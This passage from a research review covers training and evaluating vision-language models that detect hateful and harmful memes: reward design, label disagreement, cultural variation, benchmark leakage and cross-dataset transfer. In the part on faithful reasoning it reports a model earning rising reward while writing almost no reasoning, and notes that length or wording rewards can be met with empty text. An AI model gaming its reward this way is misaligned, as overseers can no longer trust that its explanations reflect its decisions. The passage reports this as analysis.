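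| Training | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| Labels and written explanations | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| GRPO, rewarding only the verdict | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| CHIL | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

Training models to imitate written explanations worked badly. On Harm-C, this training produced a score slightly below that of labelling every meme harmless. For MuPHI's "million bucks" meme, the trained model wrote an explanation in the right form but read the meme as being about financial success and still missed the reference to counterfeiting.

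Grading the explanation raised GRPO's score on Hateful Memes by less than a point, and on MuPHI it added one correct verdict out of 96. Nearly all of the large gain on Hateful Memes came from rewarding the verdict. The starting score was also unusually low, since Mei and colleagues got 75.0 from the same model with labels alone, though on a different test split.

The grader seems to matter much more on Harm-C, where GRPO without it fell 19 points below label training. CHIL's advantage over label training on Harm-C and Harm-P is less certain because the paper's table and text disagree. The table lists label-only scores of 74.2 and 66.0, but the text gives 78.0 and 74.5, which would put label training ahead of CHIL.

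Saha and colleagues again used GPT-5.4-mini to judge the explanations, rather than the grader from training. When the reward included the grader's score, all three models improved slightly at identifying why a meme was harmful or harmless, by 0.19, 0.10 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 3. Rewarding only the verdict had slightly lowered this score for two of the three, compared with label training. Measuring only the verdicts would have missed the improvement.

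The results on paired memes are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL judged both memes correctly in 20.6% of Hateful Memes pairs with CHIL, compared with 16.3% with label training. But the share of pairs in which it gave the two memes different verdicts rose more, from 18.5% to 30.9%. Both verdicts were wrong in about two thirds of the additional pairs with different verdicts.

These figures also determine the model's accuracy on the individual memes in the pairs. A correct flip gives two right verdicts, a pair with the same verdict twice gives one, and a wrong-way flip gives none:

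accuracy = correct flips + (1 − all flips) / 2

By this formula, accuracy on the pairs fell from 57.1% to 55.2%, even though the correct flip rate improved. Qwen2.5-VL had become more sensitive to a change of picture but no better at judging what the change meant. Results were better on the MuPHI pairs, where correct flips rose from 21.3% to 25.1% and there were almost no wrong-way flips. InternVL3 barely changed on either set.

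### Rewarding length, wording and agreement

In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) used a reward with five parts. The right label and the right format each count for 35%. Another 12% depends on how closely the explanation's wording matches a reference explanation, 10% on whether the reasoning is long enough, and 8% on whether the explanation is about 100 words long.

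The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on Hateful Memes and on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes labelled as propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other. The warm-up used labels, explanations and step-by-step reasoning that GPT-4.1 had written after being given the correct labels.

| Training | Hateful Memes: accuracy | Hateful Memes: macro-F1 | ArMeme: accuracy | ArMeme: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
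| GRPO without a warm-up | 76.8% | 75 | 70.9% | 33.2 |
| Warm-up only | 79.2% | 78 | 70.3% | 54 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO | 81.2% | 79 | 72.9% | 57.7 |
| Same, with the reasoning-length reward | 82.0% | 80 | 72.6% | 59.7 |

On Hateful Memes, the best model judged 56 more memes out of 2,000 correctly than the model trained with the warm-up alone. It also outperformed a related Qwen3-VL model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained with a classification layer and no explanations, which scored 78.0%. On ArMeme, though, that direct classifier was more accurate than the reasoning model, at 76.6%, and had almost the same macro-F1. Each result comes from a single training run.

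The warm-up was again essential, especially when the model had to choose among four labels. GRPO changed the verdicts more than the explanations. On Hateful Memes, the score for how closely the explanations matched the reference wording rose only from 0.50 to 0.52, even though the reward included that score.

Kmainasi and colleagues then continued training without human labels. They chose 2,000 new memes on which the model's answers varied, and rewarded each answer that matched the model's own majority answer for that meme. This slightly improved macro-F1 on ArMeme. On Hateful Memes, it made the model flag fewer memes. The model found 64.4% of the hateful ones, down from 72.9%, and cleared 92.2% of the harmless ones, up from 87.5%. Accuracy hardly changed, because the model missed about 64 more hateful memes but raised about 59 fewer false alarms.

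Gu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, trained a model on far more memes. They combined five existing datasets, including Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, into MemeMind, a collection of 43,223 memes. They relabelled every meme under a single definition of harm with five categories: discrimination, offensiveness, violence, vulgarity and antagonism. GPT-4o drafted a written analysis of each meme, two other models checked the drafts, and experts reviewed and corrected them.

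MemeGuard trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three stages. The model first learns to write out what a meme means, then learns to produce the full analysis and a label, and finally is trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward in the last stage depends on the final verdict, the five category judgments, and how closely the model's interpretation of the meme matches the reference text.

On about 13,000 test memes, MemeGuard reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 85.7% without the GRPO stage and 83.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. With so many test memes, even the 1.7-point gain from GRPO is unlikely to be due to chance. When Gu and colleagues replaced the written analyses with labels alone in the last two stages, accuracy fell to 85.0%, so the analyses helped. Without the middle stage, GRPO failed to converge.

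### Faithful reasoning, confidence or a judge's approval

Mei and colleagues argue that good reasoning should lead to confident, correct verdicts, but ExPO-HM also had more confidence in its wrong verdicts than plain GRPO did. On validation memes from Hateful Memes, the average entropy of its wrong verdicts was 0.048, compared with 0.226 for plain GRPO. An entropy of 0.048 corresponds to a probability of about 99.5% for the chosen verdict.

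The reward rule helps to explain this, even though it penalises confident mistakes. Suppose the model has probability q of being right about a meme. The average bonus is 0.2q − 0.05(1 − q) for a sure answer and 0.2(1 − q) for an unsure one, so the sure answer gets the larger bonus whenever q is above about 0.56. The bonus therefore favours near-certainty even on a meme that the model would get wrong four times out of ten.

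Mei and colleagues report that ExPO-HM's confidence nevertheless became more reliable. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the correct verdict, improved from 0.287 to 0.214. But a model that is always certain has a Brier score equal to its error rate, so fewer mistakes could account for most of the improvement.

The evidence from judge models has a different weakness, because their ratings partly measure how many hateful memes a model catches. GPT-4o mini rated how well each explanation matched a human one, from 0 to 10, and ExPO-HM scored 6.2 against 5.2 for plain GRPO. Every meme in this test was hateful, and a model that calls such a meme harmless can hardly match a human explanation of why it is hateful. If a missed meme scores 1 and a caught one 7, catching another 17% of the memes would raise the average by a full point. Across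 the eight versions of GRPO training that Mei and colleagues tested on Hateful Memes, the judge's rating rose almost in step with macro-F1.

ExPO-HM's reward didn't include the judge's rating, so the model can't have learned directly to raise it. The human ratings also support a real improvement. MemeGuard's evidence for better reasoning is weaker, because Gu and colleagues tested it with the same measures of text similarity that they had used as a reward. A higher score shows that GRPO increased the reward, but the model may only have learned to write more like the reference texts.

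These studies mostly measure whether a model's explanations are consistent, useful or similar to human ones. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to reflect how the model reached its verdict. A convincing explanation can fail to do this. One way to test faithfulness would be to swap or shorten the explanation and see whether the verdict changes.

The training runs by Kmainasi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a model relies on its written reasoning. Before they rewarded reasoning length, the model's answers became shorter while its reward kept rising, particularly on ArMeme, and sometimes it wrote almost no reasoning. It could evidently earn the reward without much written reasoning. Requiring a minimum length stopped the shrinking, but a model can meet the minimum with words that don't affect its verdict.

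ExPO-HM can also give a strange reason for a correct verdict. One hateful meme labels a picture of dogs "a group of men". ExPO-HM correctly identified the meme as dehumanising, but its output also described it as prejudice against animals.

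## What the labels measure

Almost all of these experiments count a verdict as correct if it matches the dataset's label, which is usually a majority vote among a few people who often disagree. The organisers of EXIST 2025, a competition on detecting sexism, had six annotators judge each of 3,984 memes in Spanish and English. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.282 on whether a meme was sexist. If about half the memes are sexist, two randomly chosen annotators agreed about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the finer categories of sexism, kappa fell as low as 0.103.

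People can disagree because they use different definitions. Pan and colleagues note that Harm-P counts a political meme as harmful if it could hurt any target, whereas the usual definition focuses on society or vulnerable groups. A model that doesn't flag a nasty joke about a senator could be wrong under Harm-P's definition but right under Facebook's rules, and adding annotators wouldn't settle which judgment is correct. Researchers sometimes relabel memes for a new purpose, as *Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos* (2025) did to train detectors of hateful videos.

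People who share a definition may still understand a meme differently, because they know different things or live with different norms. Some labels are also mistakes. Facebook revised some of its training labels partway through the 2020 competition, according to *Hateful Memes Detection via Complementary Visual and Linguistic Networks* (2020). If 5% of a test set's labels are wrong, a model that judges every meme correctly will score only 95% accuracy.

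### The same memes in five countries

*Multi³Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) measured cultural differences in hate judgments by showing the same 300 memes to people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. The memes came from an English-language website where users add captions to well-known pictures. The researchers dropped captions that relied on wordplay or made sense without the picture, then translated the rest with Google Translate and had native speakers correct the translations. At least five people in each country judged every meme in their own language, using the United Nations' definition of hate speech, and the majority judgment became the label. The cross-cultural study by Wang and colleagues used different memes for each language, so its labels don't show how people in different places judge the same meme.

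On average, any two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. Only the German annotators considered the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" to be hate speech. The caption refers to New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people in Cologne reported sexual offences and a dispute over refugees followed.

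Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because each panel has only five people. Suppose 70% of a country's population would call a meme hateful. A random panel of five would reach that verdict 84% of the time, and two such panels from the same country would agree only 73% of the time. Bui and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by repeatedly drawing pairs of random panels from all the annotators, ignoring nationality. These panels agreed on 79% of the memes. Against that baseline, nationality adds about five points to the average disagreement between countries and 12 points to the disagreement between the United States and India. These figures may understate the effect of culture, because the random panels mixed people from different countries.

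The team also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. About 85% of the explanations concerned culture, such as social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Another 10% concerned ambiguity and 5% language errors. But asking why two countries' labels differ encourages cultural explanations, even for a meme on which the two panels differed by chance.

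### Whose labels the models match

Bui and colleagues then tested five large models on the memes in all five languages, with and without a transcript of the caption, for 50 combinations in total. The models matched the American labels best in 42 combinations and the Indian labels worst in 30. Neither writing the prompt in the local language nor naming the country in it reliably brought the models closer to that country's labels.

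This looks like a bias towards American views, but part of it may come from how readily the models flag memes. American annotators labelled the fewest memes as hate speech, so a model that flags very few will match them best, regardless of how well it interprets the memes. The table shows percentages for models judging the image alone.

| | US | Germany | Mexico | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
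| Memes that annotators labelled hate speech | 51 | 59 | 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Accuracy of always answering "not hate speech" | 49 | 41 | 45 | 40 | 37 |
| Accuracy of InternVL2 (76B), Hindi memes | 48.4 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 40.9 |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o, English memes | 75.8 | 72.2 | 69.2 | 63.1 | 68.7 |

InternVL2's accuracy on the Hindi memes is close to what it would get by never flagging any as hateful. This result counts as one of the 42 combinations that favour the United States, but it is hardly evidence that the model's judgements lean American.

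GPT-4o's results don't fit this explanation. It matched the German labels better than the Mexican ones and the Chinese labels better than the Indian ones, although the German and Chinese annotators flagged more memes. Its closer match with the American labels may therefore reflect a real bias, but it matched only about 11 more of them than of the German labels. The American annotators also agreed with each other slightly more than the other groups did, so their labels are probably less noisy and easier to match.

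### Separating rude memes from intolerant ones

A single label can also hide disagreement about what makes a meme bad. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 items from Hateful Memes for incivility and intolerance separately. A meme is uncivil if its tone is rude, disrespectful or dismissive, and intolerant if its content threatens democracy and pluralism, for example through prejudice, calls for segregation or stereotypes that disqualify a group. A polite caption proposing to take the vote away from a religious minority would be civil but intolerant, while one swearing about a parking ticket would be uncivil but not intolerant.

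Two experts and a trained non-expert labelled every meme. After a session to align their interpretations, they reconsidered the memes on which the experts had disagreed, and a majority vote decided the final label. The experts agreed on 88% of the memes for incivility and 90% for intolerance, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.78. The non-expert agreed with them much less often (kappas of about 0.4), but the non-expert's vote could change the final label only when the experts disagreed.

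The annotators found 31% of the memes both uncivil and intolerant, 13% only uncivil, 6% only intolerant and 50% neither. Facebook's "hateful" label matched "intolerant" for 89% of the memes and "uncivil" for 80%, so it mostly reflects content rather than tone.

Political intolerance is the main exception. This category covers memes that deny the legitimacy of opposing political views or call for the elimination of political actors. Only 35% of its 63 memes were labelled hateful, compared with 92% of the racist memes and 35% of the whole sample. Political allegiance isn't a protected characteristic in Facebook's definition, so the "not hateful" labels aren't necessarily mistakes. But a high score on Hateful Memes isn't evidence that a model can recognise political intolerance.

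Herrmann and colleagues also compared the errors models make under the two kinds of label. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, both with 7 billion parameters, and tested GPT-5.1 without further training.

| Model | Label | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
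| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 16% | 21% |

The fine-tuned models mostly erred by missing harmful memes, while slightly more of GPT-5.1's errors were false alarms. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the finer labels make trained models less likely to miss harm. The figures support that, but the definition of harm also changes between the rows for each model, so they don't show whether the new labels improved recognition.

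Another of their experiments is more useful here because it tests the models against the original "hateful" label, whether they trained on the old labels or the new ones. LLaVA judged 73% of the memes correctly with either set of training labels, while Qwen judged 77% correctly with the old labels and 75% with the new. With the new labels, the models' F1 scores, weighted by class size, rose by four points for LLaVA and one point for Qwen. This looks more like a lower threshold for flagging memes than better recognition of hateful ones.

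Training on both sets of labels together worked better, raising Qwen's accuracy to 82%, with about 20 more correct verdicts on the 407 test memes. The gain could be partly luck, because Qwen's accuracy on validation memes varied widely when the team repeated the training with different random seeds, partly because some runs produced unusable answers.

### GOAT-Bench's agreement filter

How researchers select memes can make a benchmark easier or harder. For GOAT-Bench, Lin and colleagues kept only memes on which a linguist agreed with the original label. Such a filter removes most mistakes. If the original annotators and the linguist each get 10% of the labels wrong, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of the memes, and only about 1% of the labels on those memes are wrong.

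The filter also removes some contested memes. When people are evenly divided over a meme, two of them still agree half the time, so half of these memes remain. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark is contested, and a model gets 80% of the clear memes right and 50% of the contested ones. The filter raises its accuracy from 74% to about 77% without any change to the model.

In GOAT-Bench, however, the filter seems to have removed almost nothing. The hatefulness, misogyny, offensiveness and harmfulness tasks apparently lost no memes, so only the sarcasm task could have lost any. The harmfulness task has 444 harmful and 619 harmless memes, which exactly match the totals that Pramanick and colleagues list for the validation and test sets of Harm-C and Harm-P combined.

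An independent annotator would be very unlikely to agree with all 4,806 labels in those four tasks. Human annotators tested by Kiela and colleagues reached 84.7% accuracy on Hateful Memes, and at that rate the linguist would have rejected about 300 of the 2,000 hatefulness memes. Perhaps the linguist could see the old labels and rarely challenged them, or Lin and colleagues resolved disagreements without removing memes. Either way, GOAT-Bench probably contains about as many contested and mislabelled memes as its sources do.

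### What models saw in training

A score also means something different if the model has already trained on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues argue that this isn't a concern for GOAT-Bench. They write that the published descriptions of the open models' training data include none of the benchmark's memes. GPT-4V's training data is secret, but they infer from its modest scores that there was no significant leakage, since a model that had seen the answers should have done much better.

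That inference is weak, because leakage may involve only a few test items or raise a poor score only to a mediocre one. *FineVision* (2025) measured the effect of leakage on general benchmarks, such as tests of reading charts and answering science questions. Between 2.15% and 3.05% of the images in three open training sets also appeared in common benchmarks. When the researchers removed those images and retrained a small model on each set, average scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. The original scores were only 36% to 45%, so they would not have suggested leakage.

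The claim about open models may hold for the ones that Lin and colleagues tested first, but it doesn't hold for open models in general. *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) lists the contents of The Cauldron, a collection of about 50 datasets used to train the open model Idefics2. The collection includes 8,500 images from Hateful Memes, each with a question and answer. Hateful Memes has 8,500 memes in its training split, so there is no sign that the collection contains the test memes. The answers made up only 0.13% of the training mixture.

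Other developers then reused the same data. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* (2026) reproduces a list of LLaVA-OneVision's training files that includes the Hateful Memes set from The Cauldron. Bui and colleagues tested LLaVA-OneVision and four other models in what they call a zero-shot setting. Their test memes come from elsewhere, so the model's training data didn't necessarily include them, but it had probably been trained on the task with thousands of labelled memes. Facebook had based those training memes on posts from American social media groups, which might contribute slightly to the model's match with American labels.

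Exposure to labelled memes can show in a model's score on one dataset but not on another. In Civelli and colleagues' persona experiments, IDEFICS-3 scored about 92% on Hateful Memes, which it had probably trained on, but only about 62% on memes outside its training data. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that the model had never trained on labelled memes.

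"Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no labelled examples. The model may still have been trained on the task, the dataset or even the particular meme, and outsiders usually can't check this for a closed model.

Models that researchers fine-tune themselves can have a similar problem. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the original Harm-P had duplicate memes across its training and test sets, and it appears to be the first study to report results on a corrected version. These duplicates may explain part of the large gains earlier studies got from fine-tuning on Harm-P.

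### A fixed policy or the spread of judgements

One could reply to this disagreement that a moderator needs only a clear policy, not a universal truth about hate. Kmainasi and colleagues gave their annotators such a policy for Arabic memes. Rude or insulting content that doesn't target a protected category counts as not hateful, and annotators must name the type of attack in every meme they label hateful. The annotators' average kappa was 0.91, compared with 0.282 for EXIST. The datasets and annotators also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that people can apply a detailed policy consistently.

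A written definition alone doesn't ensure that annotators agree. Everyone who labeled Multi³Hate had the same definition and examples, yet the published agreement scores imply that two American annotators picked at random agreed on only about 73% of the memes. Herrmann and colleagues' non-expert had the same guidelines as the experts but still often disagreed with them. Annotators also seem to need practice and discussion. These make labels more consistent, but they can't show that the policy is right. Whether to remove political intolerance, for example, is a choice for each platform.

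A fixed policy is still a sensible standard for testing a moderation system, provided that the prompt includes the policy. GOAT-Bench's prompt doesn't include one, so a wrong answer may mean that the model misunderstood the meme or that it applied a different policy.

Another reply is that models should predict how people's judgements divide. Researchers can train a model on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer, and *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026) describes a system that does this for sexist memes. If a share q of the annotators call a meme sexist and the model gives that answer a probability p, a common loss is

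loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals the share of annotators who chose the label. If four of six annotators call a meme sexist, the model should learn to answer 0.67, whereas a majority label would push it towards 1.

The results so far are mixed. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested soft labels on sexism in Arabic text comments. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' on contested comments, but further away on unanimous ones. The models also treated more comments as contested than the annotators did. They were only slightly better at ranking contested comments above unanimous ones than a simple method based on word counts, with an AUROC 0.01 to 0.08 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. A platform that wanted to send only contested posts to human moderators would get little help from such a model.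 The comments had no pictures, so the results for memes could differ.

Small panels also measure the spread of opinion poorly. If a population is evenly divided over a meme, six random annotators will split three to three only 31% of the time, so a model that correctly predicts 50% will usually look wrong when compared with the panel.

Predicting how people's judgements vary also doesn't settle whose judgements to count. A model could accurately predict that most Germans would call the Cologne meme hate speech and that most people across the five countries would not. If people in all five countries can see the post, the platform would still have to decide which prediction to act on.

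## Why gains on one harm benchmark may not reach another

Papers usually train a model on one dataset and report the gain on that dataset's own test memes. A platform has to judge memes that belong to no dataset, so it needs the gain to carry over. There is a simple argument that it should:

1. Benchmarks for hateful, misogynous, offensive and harmful memes mostly test one ability, which is working out what a picture and caption mean together and whom they hurt.
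2. Training on one benchmark improves that ability.
3. A model with more of the ability scores higher on every benchmark that tests it.

The third premise is fairly safe if the model's threshold suits each benchmark. Researchers can check the other two by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another.

### How much of a gain carries over

Mei and colleagues fine-tuned each of the three models from their fine-tuning experiments on Hateful Memes and tested it on the other five datasets. They also fine-tuned each model on HarMeme and tested it on Hateful Memes. The larger Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 64.8 on HarMeme before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on HarMeme raised this to 91.8, but fine-tuning on Hateful Memes lowered it slightly, to 63.0.

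One way to summarise such results is to calculate how much of the in-domain gain also appears after training on a different dataset:

share of gain transferred = (cross-dataset score − untrained score) / (in-domain score − untrained score)

For HarMeme, this gives

(63.0 − 64.8) / (91.8 − 64.8) = −1.8 / 27.0 = −7%

A share of 100% would mean that training on Hateful Memes improved the model's score on HarMeme as much as training on HarMeme itself. Zero would mean that it didn't help, and a negative share would mean that it made the model worse. On MAMI, the same model scored 76.2 untrained, 82.6 after training on MAMI and 71.1 after training on Hateful Memes, so the share is −5.1 / 6.4, or −80%. The percentage is large mainly because training on MAMI added only 6.4 points, but training on Hateful Memes did lower the score by 5.1 points.

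The table gives all nine AUROC comparisons. "Other dataset" means HarMeme when the test is on Hateful Memes, and Hateful Memes otherwise.

| Model | Tested on | Untrained | Trained on same dataset | Trained on other dataset | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | HarMeme | 64.8 | 91.8 | 63.0 | −7% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | MAMI | 76.2 | 82.6 | 71.1 | −80% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | Hateful Memes | 71.9 | 86.3 | 71.1 | −6% |
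| Qwen2-VL (2B) | HarMeme | 61.1 | 90.2 | 61.3 | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | MAMI | 67.2 | 77.7 | 66.4 | −8% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | Hateful Memes | 64.8 | 84.0 | 64.1 | −4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | HarMeme | 71.4 | 91.4 | 61.9 | −48% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | MAMI | 67.6 | 86.0 | 69.1 | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Hateful Memes | 63.7 | 85.2 | 63.8 | 0% |

Training on the dataset used for testing raised AUROC by an average of 18.5 points, while training on the other dataset lowered it by 1.9. Most of the cross-dataset changes are small enough to be due to chance, but LLaVA's 9.5-point loss on HarMeme probably isn't. For Harm-P, MultiOFF and PrideMM, Mei and colleagues report accuracy, which rose by an average of 14.4 points after in-domain training and fell by 1.4 after training on Hateful Memes.

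This is strong evidence against the second premise, at least for ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence on the first premise is more mixed, because classifiers that start from nothing do learn a little that carries over to another benchmark. Sharma and Patil trained four CLIP-based classifiers on PrideMM and tested them on Hateful Memes, where their AUROC was between 58.6 and 62.9, compared with 50 for a classifier without training. Their best classifier, MemePIVOT, had scored 84.1 on PrideMM.

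All four scores are below those of the three LMMs that had not been fine-tuned, which scored between 63.7 and 71.9 on Hateful Memes. There may be a general ability to recognise nasty memes, but LMMs may already have most of what a single meme dataset could teach them about it. Fine-tuning would then mainly add knowledge specific to the dataset.

If a model could learn much more about a common ability from the six datasets, training on all of them together should help. Mei and colleagues tried this with the larger Qwen2-VL, using their RA-HMD method. The single model's accuracy was within a percentage point of the separately trained models' on every dataset, and the average difference was practically zero. Even on MultiOFF, which had the most to gain because its training set is the smallest, accuracy went from 71.1% to 70.4%, a difference of about one meme. In MemeLens, joint training did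 seem to help on one small dataset, but the model trained separately on that dataset had failed completely. Mei and colleagues' result suggests that one model can handle all six tasks with little loss, but joint training didn't bring the improvement that a common ability would predict.

### Near chance on unfamiliar memes

Poor transfer between benchmarks is an old problem. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) trained three older image-and-text classifiers on HarMeme, MAMI and Hateful Memes, one dataset at a time, and tested each classifier on all three datasets. Macro-F1 averaged 76 on the dataset a classifier had trained on and 47 on the others, where random guessing would score about 50.

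Saha and colleagues ran a similar test on four datasets, including MuPHI, their set of memes that are harmful only when picture and caption are combined. They tested ProCap, which prompts a frozen model with questions about the picture and passes the answers to a text classifier, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which they fine-tuned on labels. Each cell shows the macro-F1 of ProCap, then of Qwen2.5-VL.

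| Trained on | MuPHI | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 89.6 / 91.6 | 49.4 / 58.7 | 41.0 / 66.0 | 34.9 / 54.1 |
| Hateful Memes | 44.0 / 74.8 | 61.2 / 62.1 | 38.3 / 58.6 | 41.6 / 59.1 |
| Harm-C | 41.4 / 74.5 | 47.3 / 64.7 | 80.8 / 76.9 | 49.8 / 48.9 |
| Harm-P | 59.1 / 78.0 | 52.3 / 54.1 | 54.5 / 55.6 | 88.1 / 64.2 |

ProCap trained on Harm-C scores 80.8 there but 47.3 on Hateful Memes and 49.8 on Harm-P. None of its twelve cross-dataset scores reaches 60.

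Qwen2.5-VL seems to transfer much better, especially to MuPHI, where training on any of the other three datasets gives at least 74.5. This may be because the training corrected the untrained model's habit of flagging most of MuPHI's harmless memes. The decomposition prompt alone had already raised its score to 75.6. On Hateful Memes, training on Harm-C worked slightly better than training on Hateful Memes itself (64.7 against 62.1), which suggests that the in-domain training didn't teach Qwen2.5-VL very much.

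Saha and colleagues also tested RGCL, the contrastive method for CLIP-based classifiers, but some of its scores look wrong. After training on Hateful Memes, RGCL has a macro-F1 of 18.5 on Harm-C. With a score that low, it could have judged at most about 80 of the 354 memes correctly, so reversing every verdict would have given at least about 77% accuracy. In Mei and colleagues' version of this test, RGCL judged 61.1% of the memes correctly. It is more likely that the labels were swapped, or that the score is an F1 for the harmful class alone, than that RGCL learned to be wrong so consistently.

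Transfer between languages is also uneven. For their cross-cultural study, Wang and colleagues also trained ProCap and another specialised classifier, PromptHate, on each of six languages separately. These classifiers did well on languages close to the one they were trained on, as when PromptHate was trained on Spanish and tested on Italian, but did far worse than general-purpose models on distant ones. The memes in different languages also differ in subject and in how often they are hateful. The Arabic memes are largely about political propaganda and religious symbols, and 13% of them are hateful, compared with 58% of the German memes.

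### Different definitions

Datasets define harm differently, so a model may learn one definition correctly and then score lower under another. If this is the main problem, relabelling the training memes under the target benchmark's definition should solve it.

*Cross-Modal Transfer from Memes to Videos* tested whether fine-tuning on memes carries over to two video datasets. MultiHateClip has about 1,000 English videos from YouTube and a broad "offensive" category covering anything likely to cause discomfort or distress. HateMM has 1,083 videos from BitChute and a definition of hate close to Facebook's. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 3,000 memes from either Hateful Memes or MAMI. They tested Llama-3.2 (11 billion parameters) on one random frame of each video and LLaVA-NeXT-Video (7 billion) on 16. To train LLaVA-NeXT-Video on memes, they made 16 "frames" from each meme by rotating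 and cropping it.

They trained each model once with the original meme labels and once with new ones. To get the new labels, they showed Llama a few labelled videos from the target dataset and had it judge the memes by the same standard. If Llama disagreed with a meme's original label, a person decided. The scores in the table are macro-F1.

| Training | Llama, MultiHateClip | Llama, HateMM | LLaVA, MultiHateClip | LLaVA, HateMM |
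|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 78 | 69 | 73 |
| Videos from the same dataset | 78 | 81 | 76 | 80 |
| Hateful Memes, original labels | 73 | 80 | 70 | 79 |
| Hateful Memes, new labels | 80 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| MAMI, original labels | 63 | 75 | 57 | 59 |
| MAMI, new labels | 79 | 79 | 78 | 73 |

With the original Hateful Memes labels, LLaVA's gain on HateMM, which defines hate similarly, was 86% of its in-domain gain. On MultiHateClip, which defines hate differently, it was only 14%. Replacing the original labels with new ones raised the MultiHateClip score by 7 points for Llama and 9 for LLaVA. The effect was even larger with MAMI, whose labels cover only misogyny.

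The change of definition is the natural explanation, but the new labels also carried other information about the target. They came partly from a model that had just seen labelled videos, and when Hateful Memes was relabelled for MultiHateClip, a person had to settle 42% of the labels. The researchers also reported results from the training epoch that did best on the test videos, and each dataset had only about 200 of these, so differences of a point or two mean little. LLaVA's 21-point gain on MultiHateClip from relabelling MAMI is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

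Relabelling also changed some Hateful Memes labels when the target was HateMM, even though the two datasets have similar definitions. Evidently, two groups of annotators can apply nearly the same rule differently.

Transfer also fails between datasets that use the same definition of harm, so differing definitions can't be the only cause. Harm-C (COVID-19) and Harm-P (US politics) share a definition, but in Saha and colleagues' table, ProCap's score on Harm-P falls from 88.1 when it is trained on Harm-P to 49.8 when it is trained on Harm-C. Duplicates in Harm-P's training and test sets may have inflated the 88.1, but they can't explain why the 49.8 is at chance.

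Telling a model which kind of harm to look for may not help much either. Mei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a general prompt about hate on all six datasets, then a tailored prompt that named each dataset's harm, such as misogyny for MAMI. The tailored prompts raised accuracy by an average of 5.4 points. But accuracy also rose by 4.9 points on Hateful Memes, where the general prompt already named the right harm, so much of the improvement may come from other changes in the prompts. Naming a harm also tells the model little about how it is defined, and written guidelines had helped much more.

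### Recurring people and topics

A model can also score well by learning which people, events and phrases tend to appear in harmful memes. Saha and colleagues suspect this happens on Hateful Memes and HarMeme, where the same politicians and historical references appear in the training and test memes. If training memes that mention "Wuhan" are usually harmful, a classifier can learn to flag the word without understanding any joke about it. That would help with other COVID-19 memes but not with memes about disability.

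The failure to transfer between Harm-C and Harm-P fits this explanation, since the two benchmarks use the same definition but cover different subjects. It is less clear that famous faces are the problem. Aggarwal and colleagues picked 100 hateful memes showing well-known people, such as Donald Trump, Nelson Mandela and Adolf Hitler, and made two harmless versions of each. In one, they replaced the person with someone comparable, for example swapping Hitler and Anne Frank. In the other, they used a program to rewrite the caption.

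The classifiers' predictions mostly stayed the same when the person in the meme changed. They changed more often when the caption did, and F1 was 18 points higher on the memes with changed captions. If the classifiers had learned that Hitler's face signals hate, replacing him should have had a larger effect. For these older classifiers, the recurring clues were more likely to be words than faces. Modern LMMs recognise more people, so faces might affect their judgements more.

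All of this evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to remove the recurring names and phrases from a training set, retrain the model and check whether its score falls in-domain but not on other benchmarks.

### A misplaced threshold

The trained model may rank unfamiliar memes better but use the wrong threshold for flagging them. Harmful memes make up 35% of HarMeme's test set and half of MAMI's, so a model trained on one benchmark could easily flag too many or too few memes in the other.

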